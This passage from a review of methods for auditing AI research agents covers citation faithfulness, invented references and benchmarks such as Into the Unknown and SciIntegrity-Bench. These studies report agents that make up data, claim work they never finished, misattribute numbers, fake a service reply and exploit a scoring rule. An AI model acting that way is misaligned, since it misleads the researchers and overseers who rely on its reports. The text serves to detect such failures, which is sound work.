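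Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. ("RAG", or retrieval-augmented generation, means that a model receives retrieved documents along with the question.) They define a citation as faithful if it meets three conditions:

- The document was among those the model retrieved.
- The document supports the statement.
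- The document causally affected the statement.

A system that writes its answer first and looks for references afterwards fails the third condition by design. A system that cites while it writes may meet the condition, but only testing can show whether it does.

If the cited paper supports a claim, the auditor may not care how the agent arrived at it. Faithfulness matters more as a sign of what the agent will do elsewhere. An agent that writes from memory will repeat outdated facts when its sources have newer ones, and an agent that searches for confirmation may pass over papers that disagree. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) adds that unfaithful citations make misinformation look credible in technical fields, where users can't easily check the sources.

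Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model trained to give cited answers, on questions people had asked a search engine. They took a short phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", for which the model had cited a document, and added it to a different document that had no useful information about it. Then they asked the question again. If the model now cited the altered document for the same phrase, it was probably just matching words.

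The model did this in 12% of cases when the altered document was a random one, 57% when it was one the model had considered relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% when it was one the model had cited for something else.

The paper's abstract describes this as a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations". That figure is how often a planted phrase misled one 2024 model in the most favourable of three conditions, not the share of ordinary citations that the model added after writing its answer. The experiment shows that the model chooses citations partly by matching words, but the model may still have used the original document to write its answer.

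### Altering or removing a source

A more direct test changes what the source says. *Cited but Unused* (2026) takes a value that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaces it with a false one throughout the passages and their titles, and has the model answer again. It skips values that also appear in the question.

Suppose paper P gives the baseline's error as 25%, and the auditor changes this to 31%.

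| New answer | Verdict in *Cited but Unused* | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | The model used the source | The model may also have known the original value and deferred to the source |
| 25% | The model relied on memory | The model read the source, found 31% implausible and fell back on memory |
| Neither value, or both | Undetermined, so the case is dropped | |

The second row is the hard one to interpret. Wallat and colleagues also expect a faithful model to react when its source changes, but they count switching to other evidence or to memory as a reaction, so for them an answer of 25% doesn't prove that the original citation was unfaithful. If the model's memory and the source agree, either alone might have been enough, and changing one of them can't show which produced the answer. Small, plausible changes to the source reduce the problem because the model is less likely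 to reject it.

The test is also harder to run on an agent that can search again. The agent may find the original value on another page, so the auditor has to alter every copy the agent could reach. And many claims, such as "the baseline struggles with long documents", contain no value to replace.

Removing a source avoids the need to plant a falsehood. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, ran a small search agent on 1,000 questions that each require several facts. They deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and replayed the run from that point. They made 23,322 comparisons between the original and replayed runs, covering the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of steps.

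The typical deletion changed nothing, but the agent may still have used the deleted document. In one run, the agent needed to know the political party of Linda Lingle, a governor of Hawaii. It read early on that she was a Republican, so deleting a later page with the same fact made no difference. An auditor who removes one of two sources that agree will often see no change, even if the agent relied on both.

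A report might also never cite a page that shaped its answer. The first page the agent found identified Lingle only as the state's sixth governor. It didn't mention a party, but without it the agent wouldn't have known whose party to look up. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call such pages bridge documents and put them at 36% of what the agent read.

The 36% is probably too high. On average, deleting a document made the answers very slightly better, so some of the measured effects may simply be the agent taking a different path on a second run. The share of bridge documents is also almost exactly what we would expect if a document's effect on the run were unrelated to whether it helps answer the question on its own. Before relying on such a test, an auditor should replay some runs with nothing removed to see how much the results vary.

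*Learning to Seek Evidence* (2025) reports another problem. It tested an agent that examines parts of an image before making a prediction. When the part that a search tool had ranked first was hidden, the tool chose the next best part, with nearly the same score. But hiding the evidence that the agent had acted on made its predictions worse in a test of 77 cases.

These tests all use the model's answers as evidence of what happened inside it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* argues that judging faithfulness requires examining the model's internal computation. Most auditors can't do that with a commercial model, but they can use a trajectory to check whether the agent opened the source before it first wrote the claim. If it didn't, the citation can't be faithful. Opening the source first doesn't prove that the citation is faithful, but altering the source to find out is worth the effort only for very important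 claims.

### Invented references in published papers

Two large studies from 2026 count references to nonexistent works in the scientific literature. Both studies cover papers that people wrote, often with AI tools, so their rates are weak evidence about autonomous agents.

The first is a letter to *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz and colleagues. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) covered it on 7 May. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) explains that the researchers scanned about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers, compared each reference with the record for its identifier, and searched four databases for those that didn't match. Of 97.1 million references, 4,046 matched no existing publication, and these appeared in 2,810 papers. The system's precision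 was 91%, so roughly 3,700 of the 4,046 were likely flagged correctly.

| Period | Papers with at least one invented reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

News reports also give a rate of 56.9 per 10,000 papers for early 2026. That figure apparently counts references rather than papers, since one paper in 277 is 36 per 10,000. Most affected papers had one or two invented references, but in one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of 30 were invented. According to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the letter's authors works, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

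The steepest rise began in mid-2024, when papers written with chatbots would have started to appear. But the letter doesn't establish the cause, and it also mentions paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts. In an interview with 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz described using a chatbot to polish a commentary and checking the references. A journal editor still questioned one that the chatbot had invented.

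*MuninAI* cites an estimate of about 146,000 invented references, which comes from the second study, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). That study examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The researchers searched for each title in scholarly databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real works always fail to match, for example because a program misread the title, so the study used the failure rate from before language models became widespread as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented.

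By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN, which covers mainly social science and law, and 0.27% in PubMed Central. The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932 invented references, which *MuninAI* reports correctly. This is a statistical total, not a count of individually identified references, and it assumes that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year.

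For biomedical papers, the *Lancet* figures imply about 1.3 invented references per 10,000 at the end of 2025, while Zhao and colleagues estimate 27 per 10,000 in PubMed Central in August 2025. One likely reason for the gap is that the *Lancet* letter left out references without a PubMed identifier, a limitation that Practical Neurology reports. Invented papers have no identifier, so the letter could include one only if its reference carried another paper's identifier. The letter also estimated how many of the references it flagged were really invented, but not how many invented references it missed. Its count is probably far too low, though some of the excess that Zhao and colleagues measured could come from real works that are hard to find.

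Existing checks stop few of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. When they followed bioRxiv preprints into journals, 85.3% of the invented references were still in the published version. Some now have their own Google Scholar entries because other papers have cited them, so an auditor should look for the work itself rather than rely on an entry there.

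## Checking that the reported experiments were carried out as described

When an agent runs its own experiments, most of the evidence for its report is in the run's folder. The auditor compares the code, settings and logs with each statement about the method, the data, the number of runs and what the agent finished. For the report on method A, the comparison might look like this.

| Statement in the report | What the auditor opens | What would contradict it |
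|---|---|---|
| Method A adds a second training stage | The script that launched the runs and the functions it calls | The code defines the second stage but never calls it |
| We trained on the full dataset | The loading code and the row count in the log | The code keeps the first 5,000 rows or generates its own data |
| Both methods had the same tuning budget | The settings files and the launch commands | The log shows 40 trials for method A and two for the baseline |
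| The average covers three seeds | The log for each seed | Two logs have the same seed, or one stops halfway |
| All planned experiments finished | The plan from before the runs, and the logs | The plan names a dataset that has no log |

If an experiment's records disagree, the log is usually the best evidence of what was run. For example, a settings file may specify 100 rounds of training when the launch command changed the number to 10.

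In the MLR-Bench (2025) benchmark, agents propose a machine learning idea and write a full paper about it. Lee and colleagues cite its finding that coding agents produced fabricated or invalidated results in roughly 80% of tasks. That figure combines invented results with results that were unusable for other reasons. Newer studies distinguish these failures better.

### Fifteen open problems, 135 submissions

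*Into the Unknown*, the October 2026 benchmark by Lee and colleagues, uses problems that had no published solutions. Ten scientists, mostly current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. One was to determine how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

Each of the nine agents received the original paper, its code and data, and a specification. The specification listed the conditions for success, the files to hand in and the rules of conduct, one of which was that every number in the paper must trace to a log entry. The agents had no time limit, and the researchers relaunched them up to five times to review and improve their work.

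Each problem has its own integrity rubric for judging whether a submission can be trusted, regardless of what it reports. A separate rubric covers completeness and the scientist's conditions for success. A language model drafted the specifications and rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to them. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded each submission four times from the paper, code and logs. An item passes if at least three of the four gradings pass it, and a submission passes the integrity check only if every item on the integrity rubric passes.

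Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed. Each agent made 15 submissions, and one submission can appear in several columns.

| Agent | Failed the integrity check | Paper and code differ | Numbers contradict the evidence | False claims of completed work | Integrity items passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 90.4% |
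| Claude Fable 5 | 15 | 15 | 13 | 9 | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15 | 13 | 13 | 9 | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 12 | 14 | 11 | 59.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 12 | 57.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 15 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 54.4% |
| **All** | **114** | **90** | **85** | **68** | |

The other categories were less common: use of held-out data (23 submissions), misleading comparisons or conclusions (21), misreported baselines (15) and hard-coded results presented as computed (2).

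The pass mark is strict, but that doesn't explain most of the failures. If passing required only 90% of the items, GPT-6 Astra would pass on 13 submissions, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on nine each. The other six agents would still pass on none.

GPT-6 Astra's results call for some caution because it was also the judge and may have favoured its own work. The published categories account for at most two of its four failures, one false claim of completed work and one use of held-out data.

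In the human check of the judge, scientists read anonymised papers by three of the agents, and the judge agreed with all 41 of their criticisms about whether a paper had met its research goal. The scientists were also asked about weaknesses and scientific quality, but they were not asked to compare the papers with the logs. The check therefore supports the finding that no submission met the scientists' conditions more than it supports the count of 114.

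### A completion checker with the same gap as the launch script

One false claim of completion began with a small coding mistake. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at sizes 6 and 7, but its launch script included them only at size 7. The agent then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, using the launch script as the list of expected runs. The program reported "41/41" complete, although the agent had never scheduled the four runs at size 6. The agent continued to rely on this program in later reviews.

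An auditor who ran the same checker would get the same answer. The list of expected runs has to come from the plan or the report, not from the code that launched the runs.

In another submission, Claude Opus 4.8 had to test its method on four problems under two hardware layouts. Its script checked for results from only one layout, but the agent recorded a pass for both. For two of the problems, it had skipped the runs on the other layout and copied the figures from a configuration it argued was equivalent.

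Lee and colleagues read 64 trajectories by hand to see how common such behaviour was. In 58, the agent treated a limited check as proof that a broader requirement was met or accepted a result despite contrary evidence. In 34, it noticed an unmet requirement and went ahead anyway, and in 21 it replaced required work with something smaller or easier.

The 64 sampled submissions come from a pool of 105, not all 135. The paper describes the sample as spanning all nine agents, but 105 is the output of seven, and the list of tested models omits GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The behaviour counts may therefore be weak evidence about those two agents, which were among the three most honest.

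Giving an agent more time doesn't seem to help, since its longer runs passed about the same share of integrity items as its shorter ones. The researchers say this comparison covers all 135 submissions, though parts of the accompanying text fit only the 105.

### Running the submitted code again

Logs can be wrong or missing, so some auditors run the code themselves. The Chain-of-Evidence (CoE) Audit is the set of four checks in *ScientistOne*, a paper by researchers at Google. The current version covers 75 papers, produced by five research systems that each attempted five problems in computer systems three times. Meng and Pfister (2026) give the same count in their announcement, *Science One Framework*. The score check excludes one problem because its score depends on hardware speed.

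| System | Reported score confirmed | Broke the task's rules | Nonexistent references | Method section matches the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |

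The researchers built ScientistOne themselves, to keep a chain of evidence for each claim. They advise leaving The AI Scientist v2 out of comparisons on task rules and on method and code, because they had to rewrite much of its prompting to fit the problems. Most of its rule violations came from the mismatch between the system and the problems.

The 18 failed score checks have very different causes. In four of The AI Scientist v2's seven failures, the agent reported a score from a different experiment. One submitted program scored 22.79, but the paper gave 25.39, the score of a variant from an ablation (an experiment that changes or removes one component to see what it contributes). In two others, the program tuned itself only when a certain system setting was on, and the auditors' machine had it set differently. One score fell from 26.26 to 22.34 as a result, so the agent may have reported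 it correctly.

Several of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed because the auditors didn't have the helper files the programs needed. DeepScientist's only failure was a paper that presented a measure where lower is better as one where higher is better, which made the worst result look like the best. A failed re-run is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself show that the agent invented the number.

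The mismatches between method and code are easier to explain, because AutoResearchClaw writes its paper in a separate phase, without access to the program's logic. It can describe a beam search, which tracks several candidate solutions at once, when the code follows a simple greedy rule.

People reviewed every flag from the first three checks, but only a sample of the judgements on method and code. The audit also missed at least one violation. A DeepScientist program rearranged the columns of a table to exploit the scoring, but it escaped the audit because only two of five LLM judges flagged it and a majority was needed.

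The announcement misattributes an example. Meng and Pfister write that baseline systems often described sophisticated algorithms, such as "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers", when the code was a simple heuristic. But in *ScientistOne*, that example comes from the one paper by Google's own system that failed the check. That paper also described a search guided by a language model, but the submitted code never calls one.

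### Reading the code and running it

ReAgent, the September 2026 system in *Beyond the Text*, combines the two approaches:

1. It turns each claim into a record of the method's components, the dataset, the settings and the reported result.
2. It finds the code that corresponds to each part of the record and notes any differences.
3. It plans a run that would test the claim.
4. A second agent carries out the run. It may correct a file path or install missing software, but it may not change the method.
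5. ReAgent labels the outcome as matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced. "Blocked" means that something the run needs, such as a dataset, is missing or unusable.

The researchers tested it on repositories from AutoSOTA, an automated system that tries to improve on published models. They excluded 92 of the 188 repositories because they couldn't audit them, mostly for lack of datasets or trained models. They established the correct verdicts for the other 96 by hand, with language models suggesting possible problems. In 28 of those 96, the code didn't properly support the report. The most common problems were an implementation that differed substantially from its description (10 repositories) and leaked test data or labels (7).

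They compared ReAgent with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and with an adapted version of the auditor built by Luo and colleagues. All three ran on GPT-5.4.

| Auditor | Correct verdicts from reading the code | Share of the 28 caught | Correct verdicts from running the code | Both verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, adapted | 31.3% | 100% | | |
| Codex | 41.7% | 67.9% | 79.2% | 35.4% |
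| ReAgent | 78.1% | 82.1% | 90.6% | 70.8% |

These percentages imply that ReAgent flagged 39 repositories after reading the code and was right about 23 of them. The adapted auditor caught every bad repository because it flagged 94 of the 96. An auditor that approved everything would catch no bad repositories but would still be right 70.8% of the time, so ReAgent's 78.1% is less impressive than it looks.

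The 90.6% for running the code counts "mismatched", "blocked" and "not reproduced" as the same answer, so it doesn't measure how well ReAgent tells a false number from a missing file. ReAgent did this correctly in one case, where a report gave an image quality score of 32.24 and ReAgent got 30.66. The file that should have held the trained model contained a web page, so ReAgent called the claim blocked.

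The strongest argument for both re-running the experiments and reading the code is that eight of the 33 repositories that reproduced their reported numbers had code that didn't match the report. An auditor who only re-ran the experiments would have approved all eight. ReAgent caught seven of them by reading the code.

### Tasks that can't be completed honestly

An agent may be most likely to invent results when it has no way to get real ones. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) has 33 tasks designed to create such situations, three for each of 11 kinds of misconduct. Some tasks lack data or tools that the agent needs, and others provide evidence too weak to support the conclusion the task suggests. The agent can either finish with a report or quit and explain why.

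The researchers ran seven models on every task, for a total of 231 runs, and labelled the results by hand. They found explicit misconduct in 36 runs (15.6%). The share rises to 34.2% if runs with unsound methods but no misconduct are included. Kimi 2.5 Pro accounted for 12 of the 36 runs with misconduct, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet for one.

In that one run, the sensor file contained nine column headings and no data, but Claude reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, gave average readings, named four machines and drew up a maintenance schedule. Opening the file would have immediately shown that the report was false.

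Another task required a call to a particular AI service but supplied no access key. Qwen3.5 wrote a fake reply from the service, with a message ID and usage statistics, and analysed it as if it were real. This is harder to catch because the auditor will find a file that looks like proof of the call.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether pressure to finish was to blame. They repeated the three missing-data tasks with two different prompts, running each task three times per model with each prompt. One prompt forbade the agent to stop because of errors, missing data or uncertainty, and the other left out such instructions.

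| Prompt | Runs in which the agent made up data | Runs in which it hid this |
|---|---|---|
| With pressure to finish | 36 of 63 | 13 of 63 |
| Without it | 35 of 63 | 2 of 63 |

The pressure barely affected how often agents made up data, but it greatly affected whether they admitted it. That difference matters to a claim audit because a report that includes "we used simulated readings because the file was empty" may be useless, but that statement is true.

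The tables do not support the abstract's statement that all seven models generated synthetic data across the missing-data tasks. In the repeated runs, GPT-5.2 never generated synthetic data under either prompt. Under pressure, none of the models did so on the electricity task, which includes a week of real data. All 36 cases in the first row came from six models on the other two tasks.

The models are several generations old, and the researchers didn't measure how well their annotators agreed. They also gave language models the same checklists with either the report or the full record of the run, and accuracy stayed below 85%.

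### When the experiment doesn't test the claim

An agent can run an experiment, describe it accurately and still have no evidence for its conclusion. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for such cases in reproductions of well-known machine learning papers. Its system, ABE-Ralph, guides an agent through each reproduction and then audits the result.

ABE-Ralph starts from a contract that lists the original paper's claims, datasets, baselines, essential components and expected results, as well as what would count as failure. For DPR, a method for finding relevant passages, the reproduction fails if the older keyword method BM25 does as well or better on the main measures. After the run, ABE-Ralph checks the numbers, has a language model compare the report with the claims, and looks for the essential components in the code.

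Of 30 reproductions, 17 had at least one problem. Sixteen were incomplete, six changed the procedure without permission, and five lacked an essential part of the method or comparison. In four, the small scale of the experiment reversed or weakened the original conclusion. Two had mislabelled result files, a formatting error that has little to do with the science.

| Method | Claim to be tested | What the agent did |
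|---|---|---|
| DDIM, an image generator | It is faster than the earlier DDPM | Never ran DDPM |
| SimCLR, which learns from unlabelled images | It beats earlier methods of this kind | Queued the baselines but never ran them, then concluded that SimCLR did better than chance |
| PPO, a method of learning by trial and error | It works on continuous control, such as moving a joint smoothly | Completed none of nine continuous-control runs, then claimed success from CartPole, which has only discrete actions |
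| Vision Transformer, an image classifier | It beats convolutional networks after large-scale pretraining | Trained it on a small dataset without pretraining, and it lost |

Only the PPO report clearly misstates what the agent ran. Every number in the SimCLR report could match the logs, and the original claim would still be untested. The Vision Transformer's loss is weak evidence about a claim that assumes large-scale pretraining. To catch such cases, an auditor can ask what result would have counted against the claim and whether the experiment could have produced it.

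Checking that experiments were carried out as described is easier for a reproduction, because the original paper supplies the claim and the comparison. For new research, the auditor has to specify both, preferably before seeing the results.

Readers should treat the case descriptions as provisional, because Yu and colleagues give two different accounts of the RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) case. In the main text, the agent replaced the answer generator with a simple text lookup, but in the appendix, the generator ran and relied on its memory when retrieval failed.

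The equations and pseudocode for ABE-Ralph describe different number checks. The equations require the reproduced result to be close to the original and on the same side of the baseline. The pseudocode only confirms that the results file has an entry for the method on each dataset, so a reproduction with the wrong numbers would pass.

### Separating invented work from careless description

These studies use words such as "fabrication" for very different failures. The checklists in *SciIntegrity-Bench*, for example, also apply the term when an agent presents a correlation as a causal effect without considering other explanations. In that case the agent did run the analysis, though its conclusion may be unjustified.

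A submission by Claude Opus 4.8 in *Into the Unknown* shows why the difference matters. The agent compared five methods on five test functions and recorded ten seeds for every method on every function, which would make 250 runs. But one baseline was a fixed grid that gives the same result every time, so the agent had run it only once per function. If the other runs were complete, the real total was 205.

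The statement is false, and the task required the repeated runs. But the 45 missing runs would not have changed the results, and Lee and colleagues note that the case is not evidence of fictitious runs. If an agent claimed to have run ten seeds for a method with random results but ran only one, the reader could not tell how much the results vary.

To distinguish such cases, an auditor can record for each false statement whether any run produced the reported result, whether the report disclosed the change, and whether the conclusion still holds after the correction.

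| Case | Did a run produce it? | Disclosed? | Does the conclusion survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings from an empty file | No | No | No |
| A score of 25.39 from an ablation | Yes, but a different one | No | Only if it also holds at 22.79 |
| Ten seeds for a fixed grid | Yes, one per function | No, the log says ten | Yes |
| SimCLR "better than chance" | Yes | The report makes the weaker claim | Yes for the weaker claim, but the original one is untested |

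The auditor can give any of these answers without knowing what the agent intended. The 68 false claims of completed work in *Into the Unknown* probably include both invented experiments and errors like the one about seeds, but the published counts don't separate them.

### When the files can't settle the question

Many folders lack the records that an auditor needs. In *Into the Unknown*, 128 of the 135 submissions lacked adequate files or records, such as a log for each seed or a plan dated before the evaluation. When a log is missing, the auditor can fairly call the claim unsupported, because the agent was told to keep the log. Calling the claim fabricated requires more evidence, since the run may still have happened.

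Files can also be false. The agent usually writes its own logs, and Qwen's fake reply shows that a model can invent supporting records along with a result. A record that the agent can't edit, such as the service provider's own list of calls, would show whether the call took place.

Re-running the code is only a partial check. If it gives the reported number, the auditor knows that the code can produce that number, but not that the agent ran it before writing the report. This hardly matters for a claim about performance, but a claim such as "we chose this setting before seeing the test results" depends on the order of events, which a re-run can't establish.

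## Tracing reported numbers to the runs that produced them

A simple way to check a number in an agent's paper is to search the run's folder for it. For a reported 12%, the auditor looks for 12 or 0.12 in the result files. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried this on papers from the *Into the Unknown* benchmark and compared the results with hand-assigned labels. The search found every supported number, but it also found 50 of the 53 unsupported ones. Depending on the sample, it accepted 87% to 95% of unsupported numbers.

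The search fails because the folders hold so many values that a number with three or four digits will often match one of them by chance. To measure this, the researchers shifted each reported number by seven units in its last digit, so that 0.8749 became 0.8756. About 87% of these deliberately wrong values also turned up somewhere in the files.

### Checks that need only the paper

Older tools look for numbers that can't be right given other numbers in the same paper. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) introduced one called statcheck, which checks p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below .05. Statcheck finds each test result in the text, recalculates the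 p-value from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom (roughly, the amount of data behind the test), and compares it with the printed one.

Statcheck also allows for rounding. It accepts "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05" because the 2.0 could be a rounded 2.05, which gives a p-value of .0498, even though a t of exactly 2.0 gives .055. A check of more than 250,000 p-values from eight psychology journals found at least one inconsistent p-value in about half of the papers with such tests. One in eight had an error that may have changed whether a result was significant.

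GRIM, a test from 2017, flags averages that are impossible for the sample size. If 20 people give whole-number ratings, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so it can be 3.45 or 3.50 but not 3.47.

A misattributed number usually passes both tests because it is a possible number. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues had a coding agent check 6,978 claims in 144 AI-generated papers by reading the code and, where necessary, running it. In 206 cases, the reported result was wrong although the data and procedure were as described. Only 2.9% of these results were mathematically impossible, while 85.9% conflicted with the stored logs or other files. The paper calls all 206 "result fabrication", but a conflict with a log doesn't show whether the research agent invented the number or took it from another run.

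### How the claim-to-evidence checker works

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that tests whether a number belongs to the result the paper describes. It uses no language model, so it gives the same verdict every time.

1. It extracts every number in the paper that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. With each number it keeps the surrounding 160 characters or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption.
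2. It indexes the values in the result files, together with their labels and file paths. It leaves out the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because a number in the agent's own writing isn't evidence that an experiment produced it. It also sets aside bulk data, such as tables with more than 200 rows.
3. It finds all the entries that match at the reported precision. An entry of 0.87487 matches 0.8749, and 0.0804 matches 8.04%.
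4. It scores how many words each matching entry shares with the text around the number, and keeps the best score.
5. It repeats the scoring with ten nearby values as decoys.
6. It certifies the number if the score is high enough and no decoy does as well. Otherwise it calls the number "unattributed", or "untraced" if the value isn't in the files at all.

An early version broke the rule in step 2 by indexing the finished papers along with the results, so a number in a paper could count as evidence for itself. The researchers noticed this while labelling and fixed it before drawing their second sample.

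The score in step 4 is:

score = shared / (√all × √claim)

Here "shared" is the number of words that appear in both the claim and the entry, "all" is the number of different words in the two together, and "claim" is the number of words around the claim. Common words such as "the" don't count. Dividing by "all" stops long, generic entries from scoring well just because of their length.

For example, the claim that method A cuts error by 12% on average over three seeds gives six words: "method", "cuts", "error", "average", "three" and "seeds". If a summary file for method A has an entry labelled "average error reduction", that entry gives five: "method", "summary", "average", "error" and "reduction". The two lists share three words and contain eight different words in all, so the score is 3 / (√8 × √6), or 0.43, which is above the cut-off of 0.12.

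The decoys differ from the reported number by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in the last digit, in both directions. For 0.8749 they run from 0.8739 to 0.8759. The checker then calculates:

p = (1 + decoys that score at least as well) / (1 + number of decoys)

With ten decoys, p is 1/11 (0.09) if the real number beats them all, and 2/11 (0.18) if one decoy does as well. The checker requires a p of 0.1 or less, so a single equally good decoy blocks certification.

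One paper in the benchmark reports that an entropy, a measure of disorder, rises to 0.8749 bits. Two entries match this number, and the better match is 0.87487, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits". Most of the words in that label also appear in the paper's sentence, so the match scores 0.38. No decoy scores as high, so the checker certifies the number.

Another paper reports a result of 0.1000 for a component called the raw-sensor encoder. The value appears 24 times in the files, so a plain search would accept it. But the best match is a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker withholds its certificate. The human labels agreed with both verdicts, though the second was close.

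The method can still confuse results with similar labels. Suppose one seed cut error by 12%, another cut it by 1% and the third raised it by 1%, and the agent reports 12% as the average. The entry that holds the 12%, labelled "error reduction" in the file for seed 1 of method A, shares two words with the claim and scores 0.29. If no decoy scores as high, the checker will certify the false average.

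The checker also skips whole numbers, because most of them are counts, indices and years. The benchmark's own judge recorded errors in whole numbers, including one paper's claim of 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another's claim of ten seeds when the agent had run nine. An auditor has to check whole-number claims separately.

### Where the unsupported numbers came from

To find out how unsupported numbers arise, the researchers labelled 256 numbers extracted from 18 submissions. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors. Of the 211 real results, 158 were traceable to a matching entry and 53 were not. For 47 of the 53, the value existed in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric, run or statistic. For the other six, the annotators found no supporting entry.

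That makes 89% misattributed. But the researchers deliberately included many certified numbers in the sample, so they weighted each number by how many similar numbers it represented. After weighting, about 81% were misattributed.

| What went wrong | What the paper reports | What the value is in the files |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | An error of 0.045 for the proposed encoder | The standard deviation of a different run |
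| Wrong model | A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The baseline's fidelity |
| Wrong average | The mean error over three seeds | One seed's error |
| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for the control | The error of a different version of the model |
| Unrelated line | A multiplier of 1.57 | The duration of a step, 1.57 seconds |

The last row shows a weakness in the split. The match is probably a coincidence, because nobody would copy a duration into a paper as a multiplier. The agent may have calculated the number without saving it, or made it up. At the 87% match rate for shifted values, about 46 of the 53 numbers would have matched something in the files even if an agent had invented them all, only slightly fewer than the 50 that did match.

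The case for misattribution therefore depends on the annotators' judgement that most of the matching entries were plausible sources, such as the same measure for the baseline. Alfaqeeh and colleagues write that only a few matches came from unrelated lines, but they don't count the cases in each row, so the 81% share could be somewhat too high.

A "not found" result doesn't prove that the agent invented the number, either. Some of the six numbers came from earlier papers, and the agent seems to have worked out others while writing.

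Misattribution can also make results look better than they are. *ScientistOne* explains why The AI Scientist v2 reported scores from the wrong experiment. The model that writes the paper receives summaries from all four stages of the search, and it picked the most favourable score instead of the submitted program's score. The four labels that Alfaqeeh and colleagues use don't record whether the wrong number was more favourable than the correct one.

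The labels seem fairly reliable. Two annotators from the research team agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers they both labelled, although the first had revised four labels after a check against the written rules. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers, five labels changed, all toward "wrong source", so the true number of misattributions may be a little higher.

### "Not certified" doesn't mean "false"

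The checker certified 85 of the 211 real results, and 78 of those 85 were traceable, a precision of 92%. On submissions the researchers had set aside for a final test, 27 of 29 certificates were right. The researchers had fixed the cut-offs before labelling anything, so they couldn't have tuned the cut-offs to the labels.

The tradeoff is that the checker misses most of the good numbers. The weighted results from the final test imply roughly the following for a paper with 100 numerical results.

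| | Traceable | Not traceable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 22 | 1 | 23 |
| Not certified | 44 | 33 | 77 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

An auditor who treated every uncertified number as false would correctly reject 33 numbers and wrongly reject 44. A certificate is good evidence that a recorded result supports the number, but a missing certificate only means that someone has to check the number.

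The researchers examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. In 13 cases, the checker found the right entry but scored it just below the threshold, typically because the sentence reported several numbers and the words about the others lowered its overlap with the entry. In six cases, the decoys matched as well as the right entry, as happens in dense tables of similar results. In the other 18, a different entry scored highest, often a log line or an entry with a vague label.

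Dropping the decoy test would avoid some of these misses. Without it, the checker would have certified 103 numbers, 95 of them correctly, so the test removed 17 correct certificates and only one incorrect one. But the test also reduces the share of shifted values that the checker certifies from 18.9% to 1.3%. An auditor should leave it out only if they trust the agent not to invent numbers.

### Asking a language model instead

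Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave the same task to an LLM verifier, Claude Opus 5.5. For each number, the verifier received the material that the annotators saw first: the labelling guide, the passage from the paper and the three best-matching entries.

| | Checker | LLM verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable numbers accepted, of 158 | 78 (49%) | About 150 (95%) |
| Unsupported numbers accepted, of 53 | 7 (13%) | 19 (36%) |
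| Share of accepted numbers that are traceable | 92% | About 89% |

The similar precision figures are misleading because the sample contains more easy numbers than a normal paper does. In a paper where 66% of the numbers are traceable, a verifier with these acceptance rates would be right about 84% of the time when it accepts a number, compared with the checker's weighted precision of 95% in the final test. All 19 of the verifier's wrong acceptances were misattributed numbers, which the audit is meant to catch.

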